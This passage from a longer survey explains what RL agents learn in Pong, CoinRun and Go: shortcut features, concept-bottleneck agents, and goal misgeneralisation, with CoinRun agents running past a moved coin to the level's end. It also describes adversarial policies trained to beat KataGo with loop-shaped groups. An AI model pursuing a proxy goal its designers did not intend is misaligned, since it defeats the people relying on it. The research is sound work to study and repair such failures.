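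The human results are also an imperfect control. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and no group played the original game twice to test for this. People could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed. The agents had played far more Pong, more than 900 hours at 60 frames a second, but only one version of it, while people brought a lifetime of experience with moving objects and opponents.

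Even so, people may form habits that don't carry over. Blüml and colleagues suggest that some Ms. Pac-Man players had learned a safe route that no longer worked in the new maze, although tiredness could also explain the lower scores.

A more direct test for Pong would be to record where the agent's paddle is when it misses. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle should end up near the opponent's height, wherever the experimenter puts the opponent. We would have no reason to expect that pattern if the agent misses only because the screen is unusual.

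Probes could then show whether the agent has a feature for the ball that it does not use, or has no such feature. The winning Pong agent's low probe score in the tests on 22 Atari games is weak evidence that the feature is missing, but the test was strict and the score is an average over several variables.

### Comparing a Pong network with players' brains

An earlier study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021), found that a Pong network's features resemble human ones. The researchers scanned the brains of six people while they played Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders. Each person played each game for an hour and a half. The researchers then fed the frames from these games to DQNs that had learned to play without human data.

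A linear decoder could use the Pong network's activations to predict with 75% accuracy whether a person was about to move left or right, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations also predicted activity in brain areas that process visual movement and plan actions. For all but one participant, they predicted it better than the raw pixels, a network trained to compress and rebuild the images, or a DQN trained on a different game. The two other networks still did better than the pixels, so part of the match comes from general visual features that do not depend on learning Pong.

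To find out what the Pong network represented, Cross and colleagues labelled the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball in each frame. For every pair of frames, they calculated how much the labels and the network's activations each differed. If the network represents the labelled variables, the pairs that differ most on one measure should also differ most on the other. The correlation between the two measures was 0.53 and 0.55 for the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.058 for the raw pixels. Brain activity in visual, parietal and motor areas also matched the labels in all six people.

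This is good evidence that the later layers organise the screen by the positions of its objects, as the brain does. It does not show that the network tracks the ball, because the measure combines the labels for the ball and the opponent's paddle, and their heights are almost identical in ordinary Pong. A network that represented the opponent's height and ignored the ball's could still score well on this measure.

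The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested lost badly to a static opponent, although they came from different training runs. To separate the ball's position from that of the opponent's paddle, researchers would need to run the same analysis on games with a static opponent. The match between network and brain might then be much weaker.

### Agents that decide from named concepts

The agent whose decision tree revealed the shortcut has a concept bottleneck, meaning that it has to choose its actions from a list of quantities that people have named. Delfosse and colleagues call their design SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. It works in stages:

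1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distance, and quantities such as speed.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from this list.
4. A decision tree learns to imitate the network and replaces it.

In most of the tests, the first stage read the objects from the console's memory, a method that makes almost no errors. The researchers also trained agents of this kind, without the final tree, on a list that left out 5% of objects and got positions wrong by a few pixels. In every game except Kangaroo, these agents learned about as well as those given the list from memory.

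SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary image-based agents in all nine games that Delfosse and colleagues tested. The design also makes a shortcut easy to remove once someone has found it. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent. The new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible, because their input never included it. The results show that an agent can win at Pong without ever seeing its opponent, by hitting steep shots that are hard to reach.

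Deleting the concept of the opponent's position also removes information that is useful for aiming. This fix also requires a person to know which concept to delete.

### Why human concepts did not prevent the shortcut

The first SCoBots had the ball's position among their input concepts but used the position of the opponent's paddle instead. A concept bottleneck guarantees that people can name everything the agent uses, but not that the agent uses the concepts a person would. The training algorithm receives the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle only as numbers, and the two predict reward about equally well. The paddle's height may even predict it slightly better, because the ball flickers.

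In the HackAtari tests, colour changes barely affected agents that received objects instead of images, and SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works caused large drops in score. In Frostbite, when the ice blocks stopped moving, the scores of the two object-based agents fell from 2,821 to 60 and from 1,931 to 70.

The form of the input can affect how much an agent relies on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that saw a picture of the objects with the background removed. Against the static opponent in Pong, two of these agents scored 12, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO, even though nobody had told them to prefer the ball. Removing the background may have made the ball easier to pick out, but these agents also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so they had less time to settle on a shortcut.

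### Rewards built from named concepts

Named concepts can also help when reward is sparse, because a designer can use them to write extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues add a term to the game's own reward:

R_extra = Σ αᵢ gᵢ

Each gᵢ is a concept, such as the distance between two objects, and αᵢ is a weight the designer chooses. A negative weight on a distance rewards the agent for staying close.

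Rewards in Pong are infrequent until the agent plays well. To win a point, it usually has to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, sending the ball off at a steep angle. An agent that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to get its first reward. With an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, a new agent played its first winning shot after about 820 steps. Agents trained with this extra reward did not depend on the opponent. In the four-shot example, the policy that copies the opponent is always 3 pixels away from the ball, so the extra reward would slightly but consistently favor the other policy.

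Skiing has a harder credit assignment problem. The player loses points at every step for taking time, and learns only at the end how many gates (pairs of flags) counted. Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for being close to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 without any extra rewards. Random play scores −17,098 and people score −4,336. In Kangaroo, agents rewarded for moving towards the joey completed the level every time, unlike the ordinary agents.

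These rewards work because a person has already decided which concepts matter, much as the designers of Capture the Flag's 13 events did. An agent rewarded for following the ball plays Pong better, but we can't infer from this whether it would have learned to follow the ball if it had been rewarded only for winning.

### Choosing the concepts that a decision needs

A designer may have hundreds of concepts to choose from. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose among them automatically in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a concept as relevant if leaving it out would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

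They start with an ordinary agent that has already learned the game and use its action values, Q(s, a). The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

If every chosen concept has the same value in two states, the agent cannot tell those states apart. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that the agent cannot tell apart using that set. Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) searches for the set of at most k concepts with the smallest ε.

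Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay where it is or move one state left or right, and it earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. It may use only one concept. "The number is even" is enough for perfect play, because the agent should stay on odd numbers and move from even ones. "The number is divisible by 3" does not distinguish states 1, 2 and 4, so the agent has to take the same action in all three and leaves state 1 when it should stay. The average value is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

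These values correspond to a discount of 0.9. Staying is then worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an error of 1.9. Raman and colleagues prove that the loss from using a set of concepts is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

which gives 380 here. The true loss is about 0.4, and no policy can earn more than 10. The formula does guarantee that a set with no error loses nothing, but for other sets the limit can be too loose to be useful.

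In experiments, DRS could choose a quarter of the available concepts. When the agent received the true value of each concept, DRS beat three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, including Boxing and a version of the key grid, but did poorly in Pong. When a network instead predicted the concepts from images, with at least 95% accuracy in Pong, DRS gave the best results in that game.

Raman and colleagues' list for Pong has 228 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an object is above a certain height, and covers the opponent's position and speed as well as the ball's. DRS evaluates these concepts on states from the trained agent's own games, where the ball and the opponent are nearly always at the same height. A concept about the opponent will therefore separate those states almost as well as one about the ball, so there is little basis for DRS to exclude it. Including games with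 a static opponent in the sample should help, because the agent would then need different moves in states where the opponent's height is the same.

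## CoinRun: object features and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates every level, so an agent can't win by memorising one screen. Researchers found features for coins, enemies and hazards in the network of an agent that played the game well. But the coin is at the far end of every ordinary level, and when other researchers moved it, agents ran past it to the end, much as Pong agents had followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

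### Levels, hazards and one reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with platforms, boxes, lava pits, fixed buzzsaws and moving enemies in between. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, and a level ends when the character collects it, hits a hazard or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

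A good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin, so the reward is sparse and delayed. It is still easier to learn from than the win signal in Capture the Flag, because some levels are so easy that an agent early in training reaches the coin. The discount is 0.999 per step instead of 0.99, which also helps, since a coin 500 steps away is still worth 61% of its full value.

Agents can still memorise levels if they train on too few. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. A smaller gap remained at 16,000 levels.

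### Finding features for objects

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained for about two billion steps on freshly generated levels. Its network has no memory and receives one 64 × 64 image at a time. Two small squares in the corner of the image show the character's speed as shades of grey. Because the coin is the only reward, the network's value output roughly estimates the chance of finishing the level.

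The researchers first measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value, which is called attribution. If a is the layer's list of activations and F is the rest of the network, the contribution of activation i is

aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations rise together from 0 to a)

These contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). Averaging the gradient matters when an activation's effect levels off. Suppose F rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and the activation is now 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, so using it alone would give a contribution of 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives a contribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full amount by which the activation raised F.

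The layer has 32 channels at each position in the image. To reduce these to a few features, Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from a few thousand screens in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller tables:

table ≈ (strength of each feature at each position) × (weight of each channel in each feature)

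Neither of the smaller tables contains negative numbers, so features can add up but can't cancel each other out. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts. Most of the resulting features consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the parts of screens where it responded most. One feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and a third to enemies moving left. A fourth responded to both enemies moving right and the agent's own character. Coins usually raised the agent's value estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it.

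This method shows only the strongest examples, so a label may fit a feature less well on other examples. The coin feature, for instance, also responded to the speed display when the character was running right at full speed. The network had also never received an image with a coin in the left half of the screen, because the character is always in the centre and the coin was always to its right.

### Tracing mistakes to the features

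The trained agent failed fewer than 1% of levels, and the features helped explain some of these failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw and moved too far right to avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the platform where the character was about to land dropped out of view, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it.

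The features also explained sudden errors in the value estimate. At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own crouching character. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play. Hilton and colleagues selected all these cases by hand, so the cases don't show what share of mistakes the features can explain.

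### Blinding the agent to one kind of object

Editing the network gave stronger evidence. Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights to erase the part of the activations along a feature's direction, as in the key-grid example, so the later layers could no longer use the feature. They erased the buzzsaw feature in one copy of the network and the feature for left-moving enemies in another, then tested each copy on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

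| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit greatly increased collisions with the intended object but had little effect on collisions with most other objects. General damage to the network would have increased every type of failure. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The agent therefore used these features to avoid hazards, in the sense that removing the features changed its behaviour as expected.

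The buzzsaw edit had only about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues made no such edit for coins. It might have changed little on ordinary levels, because running right leads to the coin anyway.

### The diversity hypothesis

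CoinRun levels share the same rules and a small set of pictures, and differ only in the layout of objects. Hilton and colleagues found clear features only in the middle layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to respond to memorised colour patterns, and later ones to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects.

This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. The "only if" part holds, they argue, because a network trained with little variety can memorise its game levels, so it doesn't need to learn general features. They are less confident in the "if" part, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

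To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. They weren't told how many levels the agent had trained on. This table averages the results over the two agents, and the third column also averages over the two judges.

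| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference did not show in their training scores. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimated value rose smoothly throughout each level and the features detected background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how long each level took.

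The judgements are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 53% of the features and the other 9%. The judges could also sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value graph was, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. These problems probably don't explain the whole rise from 14% to about 85%, but the rise doesn't show whether variety makes features interpretable directly or only by improving generalisation.

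One further result fits the hypothesis less well. Hilton and colleagues retrained the agent with generated pictures for the objects, which should have made its early visual features clearer, but they still could not visualise features by optimising an image. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Later work on CoinRun adds little to this question. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) reports that an agent with a curiosity bonus came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while a DQN agent did not. But the agents trained on only 10 levels, and much of the comparison used a separate network trained on each agent's screens. That part of the comparison measures what the agents encountered more than what their own networks represented.

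### Moving the coin

The coin is always at the end of the level, however many levels an agent trains on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still avoided hazards and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

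Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a changed environment keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward here was correct, since the agent always received it for getting the coin and never for reaching the wall.

An agent can collect the moved coin often without having learned to seek it, because many coins lie on its path anyway. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and its agent collected 59.13% of the coins. A simple program that only moved right, with or without jumping, collected 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

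A better baseline is the same agent's performance with the coin hidden. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested ten agents trained with a different algorithm and found that they earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Some agents may therefore be slightly drawn to the coin, but running right explains most of their success.

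To define goal misgeneralisation without relying on an observer's impression, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One averages over possible goals R, and the other over fixed rules d for reacting to what is directly ahead:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η gives the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is higher on average. On a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave paths to a goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for mostly random paths. But the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, and the method requires too much computation for a game like CoinRun.

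Researchers can check skill and goal separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of maze games, measures how well an agent does on levels where the intended and unintended goals agree, and how well it achieves the unintended goal where they differ. High scores on both rule out general incompetence. A grid-game example in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) is less clear. Its agent, a readable decision tree, learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, which looks at least partly like a failure of capability.

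### A few moved coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and moving it in more reduced it further. In comments on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the experiment, a reader named adamShimi wrote that moving the coin in 2% of levels reduced misgeneralisation by about two thirds. The reader also noted that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin was moved in more levels.

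By a rough calculation, the incentive to go for the coin was small. If an agent that runs right misses 44.5% of moved coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' simple program did, moving the coin in 2% of levels makes it miss 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of the available coins. An agent that goes for the coin avoids this loss and does just as well in the other levels. If no coins are moved, the incentive is zero, however many levels there are.

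Agents can learn to pursue the coin even if its position varies only moderately during training. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents then collected coins throughout the level. In mazes, the goal's position had to vary more. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region near the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

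These results refine the diversity hypothesis. Varied layouts gave agents general skills and features for hazards, but the coin was still always at the end of the level. To keep an agent from relying on a coincidence like this, the training levels have to vary in a way that breaks it.

### A coin feature without a coin goal

Hilton and colleagues' agent had a feature for coins, and coins usually raised its value output. Yet when jbkjr and Langosco ran that same agent on levels with a moved coin, it too ran to the end. An example from Hilton and colleagues helps explain how this is possible. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a high wall. The network can divide the increase between them in many ways:

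| Effect of coin | Effect of wall | Coin and wall together | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

All four networks predict equally well in training, where the coin and the wall always appear together. Their predictions differ only when the coin or the wall appears without the other. Positive attribution to the coin on ordinary levels therefore doesn't show that the agent values coins wherever they are.

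Even if a network assigned high value to coins wherever they appeared, the agent might not go to them, because the value output helps to train the policy but doesn't select actions. In ordinary levels, moving right and avoiding hazards always leads to the coin, so the policy can succeed without using the coin feature. Training also never rewarded turning back for a coin, because no coin was ever behind the agent.

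The coin feature may also depend on the coin's surroundings. When jbkjr and Langosco applied Hilton and colleagues' method to levels with moved coins, no single feature represented coins. Several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the value. Hilton pointed out in a comment that these levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed display, so more had changed than the coin's position. The coin feature might also have been active but affected the value too weakly for the method to select it. Hilton suggested separating these possibilities by finding the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the changed ones.

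### Testing the value function

In a more direct test, Langosco and colleagues compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This rules out the explanation that the agent predicted a reward from the coin but its policy failed to pursue it. The network could still have had a coin feature, since information can be decodable without affecting the value.

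The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. It would have stopped by the wall if the policy had steered the character toward the states with the highest value. The policy and the value function had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they shared most of their network.

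Agents can show a similar dependence on the wall in Ninja, a game from the same collection. The agent has to reach a mushroom at the far right. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, sorted an agent's activations into eight groups, one of which corresponded to approaching the mushroom. In their examples, the activations entered this group when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one level without a visible mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on the final ledge for a long time.

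None of these tests changed a coin feature to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports such a test on an agent that looks for cheese. The researchers found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese and edited them to mark other squares. A measure of how readily the agent took the path to the marked square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese raised the measure further, so the network had other ways of tracking it. The policy clearly used these features, but nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent uses its coin feature.

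### Which cue becomes the goal

When two cues predict the reward equally well, which one the agent follows depends on the network and its training history. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such choices on a larger scale and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, 96 of them on one object and then another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The two studies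 used different objects, so neither supports a general rule about colour and shape.

Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents came to value it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. A wrong goal could therefore be hard to correct, because an agent that already runs right for its reward may learn little about the coin from further levels where running right still works. Brown and Young measured only the agents' choices, not the features they learned, and their mazes had no directional cue like CoinRun's.

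Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method compared the training data with screens from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person saw an example of each and chose the coin, and the agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward. It collected 71.70% of moved coins, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. One human choice could supply information missing from the original reward, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

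## Go: superhuman programs that misjudge circular groups

Experimenters tested what agents had learned by moving the coin in CoinRun and stopping the opponent in Pong. In Go, an opponent can run a similar test without changing the game, by steering play into rare positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent to play against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. KataGo often fails to notice that it is about to lose a group of stones that forms a loop.

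### Liberties and life

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. At the end, players score a point for every intersection they occupy or surround.

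A group is alive if its owner can always prevent its capture, and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever the owner does. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties while the other stays open. Whether a group is alive is well defined, but working it out can require looking dozens of moves ahead.

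### KataGo's inputs and training targets

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which learns from self-play and tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo also receives some Go concepts as input. Hand-written code marks stones in groups with one, two or three liberties, stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that would be safe even if the opponent made unlimited moves in a row.

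A ladder is a chase in which the defender has only one way to run and the attacker only one way to keep up the threat. It zigzags across the board until it meets the edge or other stones, so the result can depend on a stone at the far side. Beginners learn this early, but networks find it hard. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* probed a network of the usual convolutional type, which combines information from neighbouring points at each layer. The probe predicted correctly whether the defender would escape in only 59% of ladders, half of which were escapes. (Answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so guessing could score below 50%.)

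According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties, and KataGo's liberty inputs reduce such mistakes. *CH-Go* (2023) describes another program that receives liberty counts, and argues that explicit inputs make the concept easier to learn. When Wu removed KataGo's Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to train to the same strength.

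KataGo's network is also trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. A dead group's points go to the opponent, so this target is close to a direct label for life and death. Wu explains that if KataGo loses because it misjudged one region, the ownership errors are concentrated there, whereas a win-or-loss signal does not identify which part of the board mattered. KataGo therefore had much more direct help in learning what "alive" means than AlphaZero had with any chess concept.

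### Training an opponent to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker's tree search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker must be able to run that network but doesn't need to see its weights.

The first attacker exploited KataGo's decision to pass, which ends the game if the other player passes too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Just before the losing pass, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by 86 points after passing. A hand-written rule against passing early stopped this attack completely.

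Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker captured loops, and it also beat KataGo without the rule:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

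By their estimate, KataGo is already superhuman when it searches a little over 128 positions. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

More search helps only slowly because it evaluates positions with the same network. To correct the network's mistake, KataGo has to search far enough ahead to reach the capture. The attacker adapted by making the loop impossible to save earlier. In the games it won against KataGo with little search, the last chance to save the loop came 6.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 8.4 moves when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

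### A game that KataGo thought it was winning

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo plays Black and searches 1,600 positions per move.

1. White, the attacker, opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%.
2. From move 20, White builds a small group that looks dead, and Black surrounds it.
3. From move 74, White gradually surrounds the black stones in turn. They now form a ring, with white stones inside and outside.
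4. At move 189, Black could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin, but plays elsewhere. After that, nothing can save the ring.

In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until just one move before, and then the estimate drops to nearly zero. White can force a win from the decisive mistake onward, so for several moves the estimate is near 100% when it should be near zero.

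### People and other programs

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but a Go novice on the research team beat the attacker as both Black and White. On a public server, where the attacker played more than 2,300 games, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The novices' wins are weak evidence that people judge loops well, because the attacker plays badly in general. The analysis of the game above gives more direct evidence. The team's expert considered the saving moves trivial for a strong player and thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, explain that the owner of the ring can capture the group inside it, which has few liberties and no way to defend itself. Neither study gave the positions to a sample of players, so the claim that the defence is easy for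 humans rests on expert judgement. That judgement is believable because the defence requires so little reading ahead.

People can also carry out the attack. The expert learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either and continued to predict the replies KataGo would make. These rates are still remarkable for a beginner-level player, and they show that KataGo is not the only program with the flaw.

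### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. Within months, the original attacker almost never won. But each time researchers trained an attacker further against a repaired version, it found loops that still worked. These are the results from Wang and colleagues for the first two versions and from Tseng and colleagues for the others:

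| KataGo version | Win rate at 4,096 positions per move | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the rising rates don't mean that the later versions were worse. The attacker trained for the May 2024 version also won 35% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions, more than the attacker trained for that version. Training on known loops worked against known attackers. After the developer added positions from the December attacker's games to the training data, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions fell from 65% to 3%.

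Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo trained on games against each new attacker. With a modest amount of search, it usually learned to beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The repaired KataGo was also weaker than the original, which won 66% of the games between them.

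The successful loops differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. These differences are subtle to a person and hardly affect the defence, because the same idea of a group running out of liberties applies to every loop. KataGo's network seems to have learned the variations piecemeal.

KataGo also misjudges some positions that don't involve circular groups. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks moves that the rule forbids.

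### What the network may be computing

These failures are consistent with the programs having learned a substitute for "alive" that works on ordinary shapes, just as an agent in the key grid could track its location instead of whether it holds the key. The losses alone don't show what the substitute is.

KataGo's developer suspects that information travels around the loop without the network detecting when it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. For example, a program could count a group's liberties by going from stone to stone and keeping a running total. For a line of 20 stones with two liberties, it would reach the last stone with the correct total of 2. If the 20 stones formed a ring instead, the program could keep going around, and its total would rise to 4 after two laps and 8 after four. The KataGo network in the main tests has 40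 blocks. If each block passes information along by up to two points, the information could travel 80 points, or four laps of this ring.

This hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo's input already marks groups with three liberties or fewer. The network therefore has the correct count when the ring is one move from capture. It must either fail to use that count properly or give more weight to other information.

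Wang and colleagues examined the network using pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but left every group's liberties and the best next moves unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Almost nothing else differed, so this comparison is better evidence that the ring itself causes the error than the lost games are.

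At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels also differed between the original network and one trained on loops, but showed no unusual change in a control pair where the ring was already open. The network therefore responds to loops consistently, but these channels may only pass on a mistake from earlier layers. The networks trained on loops began to diverge clearly from the others at around layer 21.

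The researchers compared only a few pairs and did not edit the channels. A direct test would copy the channels' values from the open ring into the closed one and check whether this corrects the value estimate. A linear probe for liberties could test the counting hypothesis, which predicts that the probe's readings will be too high on loops.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points in a single layer, instead of a convolutional network. The program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move, so convolution is not essential to the flaw. They suggest that self-play may be responsible, because an agent that plays only against itself has little reason to explore unusual shapes.

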